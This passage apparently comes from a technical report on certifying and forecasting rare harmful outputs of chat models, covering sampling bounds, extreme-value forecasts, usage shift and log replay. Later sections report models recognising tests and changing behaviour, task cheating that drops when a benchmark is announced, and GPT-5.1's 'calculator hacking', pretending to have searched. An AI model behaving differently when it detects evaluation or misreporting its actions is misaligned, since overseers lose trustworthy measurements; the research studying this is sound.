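Sequential Monte Carlo is a related technique that suits text because it can work on unfinished replies. A program generates many replies at once, drops those that seem unlikely to become harmful, copies those that seem likely to, and tracks the weights. Nazeri and colleagues describe a 2024 version by Stephen Zhao and others, who trained a predictor of harm to guide which replies are kept. Either technique can give a wrong estimate if the score used to select replies is misleading. When a reply looks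 harmless until its last sentence, the program may drop it early and report a rate that is too low.

Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to the internal states of the same kind of tiny models that Wu and Hilton used. They wanted to avoid the estimates of zero that importance sampling often gave for the rarest events. But their method draws internal states from a distribution fitted to real ones, and any error in the fit biases the estimate.

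When overestimates and underestimates counted roughly the same, splitting was more accurate than Wu and Hilton's recombination method on two of the three models tested and about equal on the third. Recombination, which tends to overestimate rare events, could perform better when underestimates counted as much worse. A safety tester might prefer the method that errs upwards, but this tendency doesn't guarantee that any particular estimate is high enough to serve as an upper bound.

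### Forecasting from the worst prompts

The methods described so far estimate a rate for a distribution the tester can sample from. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI developer Anthropic, ask in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* how bad the worst prompt will be when a service receives far more prompts than anyone tested.

One way to estimate rates too low to observe directly starts with the elicitation probability, the probability that a given prompt leads the model to a given behaviour. Two prompts may both get harmless replies in a test, even if one would produce a harmful reply 1 time in 100 and the other 1 time in a trillion. Their elicitation probabilities distinguish them, and the prompts with the highest values carry most of the danger.

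To predict values higher than any in the test, Jones and colleagues use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel family, fits the score

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

where p is the elicitation probability. If they are right, then for high scores

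ln(1/n) = aψ + b,

where 1/n is the share of prompts that score above ψ. This is a straight line. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend the line to larger values of n.

Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose 1 prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and 1 in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Continuing this pattern gives predicted exponents of about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000, or probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%. An evaluation of 1,000 prompts might therefore produce no harmful replies, even though the forecast for 100,000 prompts includes one that produces a harmful reply about once in 60 attempts.

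Extrapolating along the line magnifies small errors. If the 1-in-1,000 value were about three times lower, the prediction for 100,000 prompts would be 0.3%, and if it were three times higher, the prediction would be 6.4%.

#### How far off the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from evaluations of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared these forecasts with the results for much larger sets. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts in the evaluation. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

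| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average factor of at least 3,000. The extreme-value forecasts were too low less often than the baseline forecasts (34% against 72%), but they would still have failed as upper bounds about a third of the time.

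Most of the experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, because a single run of the model gives it. To allow for other wordings, Jones and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and counted any reply containing a telltale keyword. The average error for the highest probability was only a factor of 1.5 (0.17 on a log10 scale). However, a hundred replies can't measure probabilities much below 1%, so this result applies to prompts that fail fairly often. The experiment also took a million replies, no fewer than a large plain test.

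#### What the forecast assumes

Jones and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. A forecast based on ten prompts can change with the evaluation set, which may be too small to show how the extreme tail behaves. They justify the Gumbel family partly by an analogy with the steady improvement of language models during training, which they offer as intuition. Their forecasts have no uncertainty ranges. They assume that prompts after release come from the same distribution as the evaluation prompts, though they note that people may adapt their prompts to the model or find new uses for it.

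The researchers could check forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the evaluation used. They expect the line to hold further out, but checking that would take millions or billions of prompts. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, an evaluation of 1,000 prompts would have to be extended by a factor of 100,000 to cover just the first day.

Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a way to measure elicitation probabilities with less computation, and Angell and colleagues later used it in their own forecasts. They randomly selected 30% of 7,725 reworded requests and used them to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions were close. If they split the set by individual rewording, as the description suggests, nearly every original request had versions in both groups, which would make prediction easier than it is for unfamiliar requests.

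### Adding up the harmful branches

Nazeri and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the rate of harmful replies to a single prompt, with no sampling error. They treat the model's possible replies as a tree that branches at each token, where the probability of reaching any point is the product of the probabilities along the way. Adding up the probabilities of all the harmful replies would give the exact rate, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁶⁴⁰ possible replies of 128 tokens.

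They therefore explore a small part of the tree. At each step, the program extends the branch with the best score, which combines the branch's probability with how closely the model's internal state resembles its state during harmful replies. Suppose three tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 lead to text that the judge labels harmful. Under the rule that a reply stays harmful whatever follows, the branch contributes

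0.01 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 10⁻⁵.

If the program then finds a separate harmful branch with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶, the total rises to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The true rate for this prompt can't be lower than this total, because unexplored branches can only add to it. The search relies on guesswork, and a poor guess leads the program to harmless branches, which leaves the bound too low to be useful but still valid.

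Nazeri and colleagues ran seven experiments on three openly available models, with a budget of about 1,000 tokens for each setting. In the first five, plain sampling found no harmful replies. The tree search gave lower bounds above zero, from about 10⁻³⁹ to 10⁻⁶, in all but two settings. The comparison somewhat overstates the search's advantage, because the reported upper limits imply that plain sampling produced only 11 to 95 replies within the token budget.

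In the last two experiments, at a temperature of 1.0, harmful replies were common enough for plain sampling to find them, and the tree search did far worse. In one setting, 10% of the sampled replies were harmful, which gives a lower bound of 2.7% on the harmful-reply rate at 95% confidence. The tree search gave a lower bound of only 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, because the few harmful branches it found accounted for almost none of the total probability of a harmful reply.

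The bound also depends on how accurately the judge identifies harmful replies. In six of the experiments, a reply counted as harmful if it contained a word or phrase from a short list, so a refusal that mentioned one of them would have counted too. Each bound holds for only one prompt at one temperature. Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend the method to distributions of prompts, which the certificates in the previous section already cover by sampling.

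#### Why there is no matching upper bound

To establish an upper bound, the program would have to show that most of the tree is harmless. It can identify a branch as harmful after a few tokens and count all of its continuations as harmful, but it must follow a harmless reply to its end because any later token could lead to harm. If the tokens of a 128-token reply have a typical probability of 0.8, the whole reply has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹³. Checking that reply rules out only that fraction of the tree's total probability, so ruling out even half would take more than a trillion replies.

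Nazeri and colleagues therefore compute their upper bounds from ordinary sampling with the Clopper–Pearson method. These bounds ranged from 3.8% to 28% in their experiments. For one prompt, they bounded the rate between 0.00004% and 5%.

### Guarantees, estimates and searches

The methods produce numbers that look alike in a safety report but support different claims.

| Output | What it is | What it depends on |
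|---|---|---|
| Upper bound from plain sampling | A guarantee at a stated confidence | Random sampling and a correct judge |
| Lower bound from Nazeri and colleagues | A guarantee that the rate is at least this high | A correct judge, for one prompt and its settings |
| Rate from Angell and colleagues | An estimate | The less safe version showing the same failures as the original |
| Rate from Parulekar and Liu | An estimate | A good match between fitted and real internal states |
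| Forecast from Jones and colleagues | An estimate | The shape of the tail and an unchanged distribution of prompts |
| Harmful replies found along the way | The result of a search | Nothing beyond the judge, if the search finds any |

A search that finds nothing has no such standing, because it may have looked in the wrong places.

Estimates can still save a developer money. A zero-failure test for a harmful-output rate below one in a million takes 3 million conversations. If importance sampling suggests a rate of 10⁻⁵, about 30 of those conversations would be expected to be harmful, so the test would almost certainly fail. The developer can repair the model first, using the harmful replies already found. If the estimate is 10⁻⁸, the test is probably worth running, but the developer still needs all 3 million conversations to claim the bound.

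## The unknown usage distribution

A bound from test conversations holds only for the test distribution. If users bring a different mixture of conversations, the harmful-output rate in use can be higher or lower than the tested rate, even with the same model, judge and settings.

### The operational profile

Software engineers have long tried to solve this problem by specifying the usage distribution before testing. John Musa and his colleagues introduced such a specification, the operational profile, in 1987. Musa explains in *The Operational Profile* (1996) that the aim was to make testing as realistic as possible, so that measured reliability would reflect real use.

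Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define the profile as a program's inputs and their relative frequencies. In an example from Musa (1999), 18% of a telephone system's operations are one kind of answered voice call, 17% are the same kind of call unanswered, 15% are fax calls, and the rest are other operations. Testers choose test cases in these proportions, so the failure rate they measure should match the rate in service.

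The method assumes someone can supply the profile. Musa and Ackerman suggest studying existing systems to find the frequencies and, for acceptance tests, having the buyer and supplier agree on a profile. Unlike a telephone system, which has a limited list of operations, a chat model accepts any text. Its developer therefore has to group conversations into types, and the grouping is partly arbitrary.

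If type i makes up a share fᵢ of conversations, and a conversation of that type has a probability hᵢ of containing a harmful response, the harmful-output rate is

p = f₁h₁ + f₂h₂ + f₃h₃ + …, adding one term for each type.

The table shows an invented model with three types of conversation.

| Type of conversation | Share in the test | Share in use | Harmful conversations per million of this type |
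|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 94% | 0.1 |
| Health | 1% | 5% | 20 |
| Emotional distress | 0.1% | 1% | 500 |

The harmful-output rate is 0.8 per million in the test and 6.1 per million in use. The rate is higher in use because users talk about health and distress more often than the tester expected.

Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a reliability figure applies only to a product in a particular environment. They noted that an operating system's reliability, for example, differs greatly from one site to another. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody could measure how much stress an environment puts on software. Chat models have the same problem, since there is no scale, comparable to the load on a bridge, that runs from a question about bread to a message from someone in distress.

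### How much the rate can rise

A tester who doesn't know the usage distribution may still be willing to assume that it is close to the test distribution. How much this helps depends on what "close" means.

One common measure is the total variation distance, d. This is the largest difference between the shares that the two distributions give to any group of conversations. Harmful conversations are one such group, so

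rate in use ≤ tested rate + d.

Suppose the tested rate is one in a million and d is 1%. The rate in use could then be about 1%, or 10,000 times the tested rate. This would happen if the test were entirely in English, 1% of users wrote in another language, and the model always responded harmfully in that language. To guarantee that the rate in use is at most double the tested rate, d would have to be one in a million or less.

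For a list of types, d is the sum of the increases in share. In the table, health rises by 4 percentage points and distress by 0.9, so d is 4.9%. The bound is therefore about 4.9%, some 8,000 times the actual rate in use. It is loose because it allows for every additional conversation being harmful.

A limit on ratios works much better. If no conversation is more than w times as common in use as in the test, each term in the sum for p can grow by a factor of w at most, so

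rate in use ≤ w × tested rate.

Distress has the largest increase in the table, from 0.1% of conversations in the test to 1% in use, so w is 10. The bound is 8 per million, and the actual rate is 6.1 per million. But w must also cover differences within each type. If the test's health conversations were mostly about colds and users' are mostly about overdoses, some conversations could be hundreds of times more common in use than in the test. If a conversation can occur in use but never in the test, w is infinite.

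A tester can allow for exceptions by combining the two approaches. If the ratio is at most w for all but a share e of real conversations, the rate in use is at most w times the tested rate, plus e. If the tested rate is 1 per million, w is 10 and e is 10 per million, the bound is 20 per million, and half of it comes from the exceptions.

#### Estimating d and w

Before release, there are no real conversations with the new model to compare with the test. Evaluators can use logs from an earlier model instead, but this comparison can prove only that the distributions differ, not that they match.

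Any program that tries to tell test conversations from real ones gives a lower limit on d. If it labels share a of test conversations and share b of real ones as tests, d is at least a − b. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison from OpenAI, in which GPT-5.2 labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of standard evaluations, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. d is therefore at least about 93%, which makes the bound on the harmful-output rate in use practically useless.

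Even if the program can't tell the two sets apart, d may still be far too large. A difference that affects 1 conversation in 10,000 would hardly change the program's accuracy, but it could raise a rate of one in a million a hundredfold. Counting identical conversations doesn't help either, because most long conversations occur only once, so even two samples from the same distribution would have almost none in common.

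Estimating w is even harder, because the largest ratio may belong to a type that is very rare in the test. If a type appears once in a million test conversations, its true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 per million, so its ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 200. Sorting conversations into broader types makes the ratios easier to estimate but hides the differences within each type. In practice, a tester who uses either bound has to assume a value for d or w.

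### Separate bounds for each type

The developer can test each type separately to avoid assuming how common each one is. The overall harmful-output rate is a weighted average of the rates for the types, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If every type has a rate below one in a million, so does any mixture of them.

This takes 3 million clean conversations for each type, so three types would need 9 million and a thousand would need 3 billion, which would cost $60 million to generate at the price assumed earlier. The developer doesn't have to raise the confidence level to allow for the number of tests, as long as the model must pass all of them. A model that exceeds the limit for any one type has at most a 5% chance of passing that type's test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all.

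The guarantee has to cover a service whose users are all in the worst category. Even if each type's rate were known exactly, the limit for the model in the table would be 500 per million, about 80 times its actual rate in use. An approving body could reduce this limit by setting maximum shares for sensitive types, much as aviation regulators publish accepted probabilities for rare flight conditions. If it accepted maximums of 2% of use for distress and 10% for health, the limit would fall to about 12 per million. It would need evidence for those shares and would have to check them after release.

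Testing each type separately protects against changes in how common the types are, but not against changes within a type, such as the move from colds to overdoses. Splitting health into smaller types would help with that change, but each new type requires testing another 3 million conversations, and nobody can confirm that the harmful-output rate is constant within even the smallest type. The developer could state that the model is intended only for the types it has tested, but users may ignore this, just as doctors prescribe drugs off-label.

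### Conversations that nobody listed

A list of types can also be incomplete. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the share of future conversations that will belong to types missing from a sample:

number of types that appear exactly once ÷ number of conversations in the sample.

This works because, when one conversation is removed from the sample, its type is missing from the rest only if that type appeared exactly once. The share of such conversations is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next conversation will be of a new type. If 2,000 types appear exactly once among a million logged conversations, about 0.2% of future conversations should belong to types not in the log.

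The estimate depends heavily on how finely the tester divides the types. With ten broad topics, every topic will appear many times and the estimate will be zero. If each distinct text counts as its own type, nearly every conversation will be new and the estimate will be close to 100%. The formula also does not measure harm. In the worst case, every conversation of an unseen type is harmful, and an unseen share of 0.2% alone produces a harm rate 2,000 times a target of one in a million.

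The tester can get a guaranteed limit instead of an estimate by fixing the list of types and then drawing new conversations. If 3 million are drawn and all fit the list, then at 95% confidence, at most one in a million conversations in the population falls outside it. As with Good–Turing, this holds only for the population that supplied the conversations. Next year's users, or users of a new feature, may bring types that were absent from that population.

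Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release for misaligned behaviour that their existing categories didn't cover, and found none. They assumed their search would catch any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour that occurs in 2.86 of every 100,000 conversations would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten new behaviours at this rate, the chance of missing at least one would be at most about 5%.

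The result is informative if the search is as sensitive as Williams and colleagues assumed. Their evidence for that is one earlier behaviour, which they call calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The search method would have found this behaviour before release, but they describe the evidence as limited because the behaviour was fairly common. Ten undetected behaviours, each just under the threshold, could also add up to almost 3 failures per 10,000 conversations.

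### Sampling real traffic

Once a model is in use, its developer can sample the usage distribution directly. A service with 100 million conversations a day could first release a new model to 1% of its users and collect 3 million conversations in three days. If the users are a random 1% and the judge finds no harm, the bound applies to real use in those three days.

Testing on real users exposes some of them to harmful outputs, which simulated tests avoid. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, about 30 users have harmful conversations before the test ends. Usage can also change afterwards, as people discover what the new model does well. If the first users are volunteers, they may differ from everyone else from the start.

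Logs also omit some users and conversations. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, employees, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' products that use OpenAI's models. If the excluded conversations made up a fifth of all use, the overall harmful-output rate could be as high as 20% even if the included conversations contained no harmful outputs. People may be especially likely to use temporary chats for sensitive topics, though the study has no data on this.

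OpenAI also searches its logs for failures, using a method it describes on its alignment blog. AI judges identify conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then assess whether the model's behaviour might be responsible. This can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Because the search doesn't sample conversations at random, the number of failures it finds can't be used on its own to estimate a rate.

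#### What the logs show about distress

Published studies of conversation logs mostly report topics too broad to show how often a sensitive type of conversation occurs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides the most useful published figures, which estimate the share of users who show signs of serious distress. The last column applies these percentages to the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently reported, according to Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics.

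| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal thoughts, plans or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong to more than one group, so the rows can't be added together. For suicide, the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

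OpenAI calls these estimates initial and expects they may change materially. At such low rates, small differences in measurement have a large effect. OpenAI also accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. Even clinicians who rated the model's replies agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

The figures describe users, and a harmful-output rate also depends on how likely the model is to respond badly to them. OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable responses in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide. The remaining 9% can't be multiplied by the 0.05% of messages to get a rate of 45 harmful responses per million messages. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it cautions that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

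The shares still help show where a certificate would fail. Suppose a developer certifies a model at one in a million on traffic in which 0.05% of conversations involve suicidal thoughts. Another company then uses the model in a counselling app, where half do. These conversations are 1,000 times as common in the app, so w is at least 1,000, and the certificate can support a bound no lower than 1 in 1,000 there.

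### Replaying old conversations on a new model

A developer who has logs from an earlier model can use them to test the next one before release. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took random user messages from ChatGPT logs, kept the conversation before them, and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 then judged each reply against 20 categories of harmful or dishonest behaviour. After the new model's release, they applied the same judge to its real conversations and compared the rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models in use between August 2025 and March 2026.

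The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies. The forecast comes from replaying conversations with GPT-5.2.

| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
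| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. OpenAI's usual test, which consists of prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 of them. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, replay was right in 20 and the usual test in 16.

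The forecasts were less impressive when compared with simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as GPT-5.2. Replay beat this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average. Williams and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, then revised them after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at its real rates.

A forecast of this kind is not an upper bound. For GPT-5.4, the real rate was higher than the forecast in 12 of the 20 categories. The worst error was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted.

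#### How much of the error came from changes in use

Williams and colleagues separated the effect of changing conversations from the effect of imperfect simulation. They replayed GPT-5.2's conversations and GPT-5.4's own conversations on GPT-5.4, in the same simulated environment. The two results differed only because of the conversations, by at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category. The largest errors came mostly from the simulation, which used different software from the live service and couldn't always reproduce tools such as web search.

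This is the best available evidence that the usage distribution can be fairly stable from one model to the next. It doesn't show that w was 2.5, because one type of conversation could have become much more common without much changing the average for its category. The models were also successive versions of the same product, released a few months apart, and Williams and colleagues caution against assuming the same stability when a model gains major new abilities. The rate in a typical category varied more between weeks under a single model than it changed from one model to the next, although OpenAI also changed the model's instructions while it was in service.

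A more basic limitation of replay is that the users in the logs were responding to the old model. If the new model replies differently, a real user might ask a different question next, which the logs can't show. Williams and colleagues therefore tested only one new reply at a time. In early experiments, they found no meaningful benefit from simulating more turns. That is reassuring for the common failures they tracked, but harm that builds up over many turns could depend on replies the old model never gave.

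The old model's writing also remains in the conversation. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether transcripts of real use looked like tests. Which model had written a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in their answers. Regenerating up to nine of the last messages with another model didn't remove the effect.

Replay also does not make very rare failures easier to find. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it.

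#### Replay without private logs

OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see real conversations, because users' chats are private. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations.

They replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations on each of three models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private logs. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside body could use this method to look for large differences between companies' models. However, WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT, so the method may work less well for other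 companies' services. The forecasts cover failures that occur at least about once in 100,000 replies, and nobody has checked them at one in a million.

### Users who keep trying until they succeed

The bounds so far assume that a usage distribution exists, even if nobody knows it. Some users choose each message based on how the model answered the last one. Their conversations depend on the model's weaknesses, and improving the model changes what they try next.

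Persistence alone can make a harmful response likely even when the rate per attempt is low. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful response, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Someone who learns from each refusal may need far fewer attempts. Changes in wording can have a very large effect, as in the experiments by Angell and colleagues described earlier.

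Successful users can also tell others what worked. In the earlier example, a service has 100 harmful conversations among 100 million a day. If someone published a wording that works half the time, and people used it in 10,000 conversations a day, the service would have about 5,100 harmful conversations a day, 51 times the earlier rate. Only 1 conversation in 10,000 would have changed, so d would be 0.01%.

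A tester can account for adaptation by treating a whole search as one trial. The tester fixes a procedure for choosing each message and a budget, such as 50 messages, and counts the search as successful if any response is harmful. If none of 3,000 independent searches succeeds, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the procedure succeeds less than 1 time in 1,000. C3LLM's fourth way of drawing questions, which takes account of refusals, is a simple version of this approach. The result applies only to that procedure and budget, and people may invent a better procedure soon after the model's release.

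A certificate that held for every possible input would cover these users, but researchers have achieved such certificates only for very narrow sets of inputs. A provider can also limit the damage by, for example, suspending accounts after several suspicious attempts. If each person gets at most ten attempts and none has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the person's chance of succeeding at least once is below 1 in 1,000. For this bound to hold, the provider would have to stop people from opening new accounts, and would still need evidence that no wording succeeds more often than 1 in 10,000 times.

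Most users who adapt to a model mean no harm. People who get a good answer about a contract may next ask about their medical results. A developer who improves a model's medical answers may therefore lower the harmful-output rate in health conversations while increasing the number of those conversations, so the overall rate could rise or fall.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also respond differently when it detects a test. Suppose it detects a share r of test conversations, never responds harmfully in those, and behaves normally in the rest. If it never misclassifies real use as a test, the harmful-output rate measured in testing is (1 − r) times the real rate. If r is 90%, a model with a real rate of 1 in 100,000 would appear to meet a target of 1 in 1,000,000.

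Mathematically, this is an extreme mismatch between test and use. The model reacts to some clue, such as an exam-style question or an unrealistic file, that is common in tests and rare in real conversations. A model can't recognise a test that contains no such clue, which is an important advantage of replaying real conversations.

#### How often models recognise tests

Li and colleagues showed 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones and asked up to five questions about each. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, where guessing would score 50%. The results ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest scored highest.

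These scores show what models can do when asked, but not whether they consider the question on their own. Williams and colleagues also examined the reasoning text that GPT-5.2 produces before its answer. This text included a statement that the model was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of such tests, depending on the group, and in 0.018% of real conversations. In replayed conversations, all the measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

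Test recognition seems to be spreading and increasing. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no test recognition to nearly the level of US models within a few months. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, for which Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic's judge linked signs of test recognition to a specific choice the model made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

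The true figures could be higher, because a model can recognise a test without saying so and methods for reading its internal activity are imperfect. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic concedes in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

#### What recognition does to behaviour

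To correct a tested rate, a developer would need to know how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence is mixed. In some experiments, models behave better when told they are being tested, as safety testers fear. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The line reduced cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34% of attempts to 7%, but cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one task for this comparison, and peralice calls it very tentative. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that a similar notice reduced the measured bias of almost all the models that received it.

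Other results suggest a small effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments by Knecht and colleagues, who inserted or removed statements about being tested in the reasoning of openly available models. This changed the models' answers very little, if at all. However, models may still recognize a test after the statement is removed, so the experiments don't settle how much recognition itself affects their answers.

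Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study, published in November by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, that compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use of OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. The models said they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Yet all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

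Success depended on what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they were supposed to respect warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions and that they should therefore ignore the warnings. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test cases and real cases were only roughly matched and that six models are a small sample.

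A developer therefore can't divide the tested rate by 1 − r, because neither r nor the direction of the effect is known for a new model. The developer could run the same conversations with and without the clues it knows about and report the higher rate, but the model may respond to clues that nobody has noticed. Researchers with access to the model's internal activity may be able to suppress its recognition of tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved as it did with real users. They knew what difference to look for because they had created it. In at least one other case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

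## Whether a bound can support sign-off

An official who wants to approve a release on the strength of a certificate needs an argument with six premises:

1. The judge labels conversations correctly, or testers have allowed for its errors.
2. The sample is valid: testers drew conversations independently and followed a stopping rule chosen in advance.
3. The upper bound is below the target rate.
4. People will use the model in ways that resemble the test.
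5. The developer releases the same system that it tested.
6. The target rate is acceptable.

A developer can satisfy the second and third premises with money and planning. The first becomes expensive to satisfy when the harmful-output rate is low, because people then have to read hundreds of thousands of unflagged conversations. Nobody can establish the fourth before release, and the bounds that allow for a change in the mixture of conversations hold only if the change stays within an assumed limit.

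Small doubts about these premises can matter more than the bound itself. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, point out that engineers can rarely be certain that a safety claim is true. Strigini (2025) illustrated the consequence in slides for a workshop. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure of an argument for a failure probability of 10⁻⁷, and thinks that the probability could be 10⁻² if the argument is wrong. The assessor should then expect failure with a probability of

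0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³,

which is 10,000 times the claimed figure.

Suppose the bound for a chat model is 1 in a million, but the official sees a 10% chance that the judge or the test distribution was badly wrong and the true rate is 1 in 1,000. The overall figure is then about 1 in 10,000. Another 30 million test conversations would barely change it, but cutting the 10% chance to 5% would roughly halve it. Strigini also recommends backup claims that hold even if the main argument fails. If separate evidence about an output filter limited the rate to 1 in 100,000 even if the judge or test distribution was badly wrong, the overall figure would fall to about 2 in a million.

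Such doubts are reasonable even after a thorough assessment. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where the assessment before operation was badly wrong.

### When the system changes after the test

The certificate covers only the combination of components that testers sampled. A chat service combines a model's weights (the numbers set by training) with the provider's system prompt (instructions the model receives before the user's first message), filters, and tools such as web search. The provider can change any of these after the test.

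Even a repair needs new evidence, since a bad one could in principle raise a model's failure rate from one in a million conversations to every conversation. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini saw only one way to become confident that a repaired program was even as reliable as before, which was to run it for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair. They also cited evidence that some large programs reach a stage where a fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

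The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) states that "a modified system is a new system". Editing one part of a conventional program can affect other parts. Retraining a chat model carries a greater risk of this, because the same weights produce its replies on every subject. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends that reviewers fully understand each change and define its scope. A developer can list the examples it added to the training data, but not everything the new weights will do differently.

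#### How much to test again

The safest policy is to repeat the whole test after every change. At the earlier price of $60,000 for 3 million conversations, generating the conversations for weekly tests would cost about $3.1 million a year. A large developer could afford that, though it might also have to measure the judge's errors again for each version.

A smaller test is enough if the change can affect only some conversations. Suppose a provider adds a tool that the model can use in 1% of conversations, and the software guarantees that the other 99% run exactly as before. To keep the added risk below one in a million, the provider has to show that fewer than one in 10,000 conversations with the tool are harmful. That takes 30,000 clean conversations instead of 3 million. If the old bound was also one in a million, the total risk is at most two in a million. Each bound holds with 95% confidence,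 so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. This method doesn't work for new weights or a new system prompt, which can affect any conversation.

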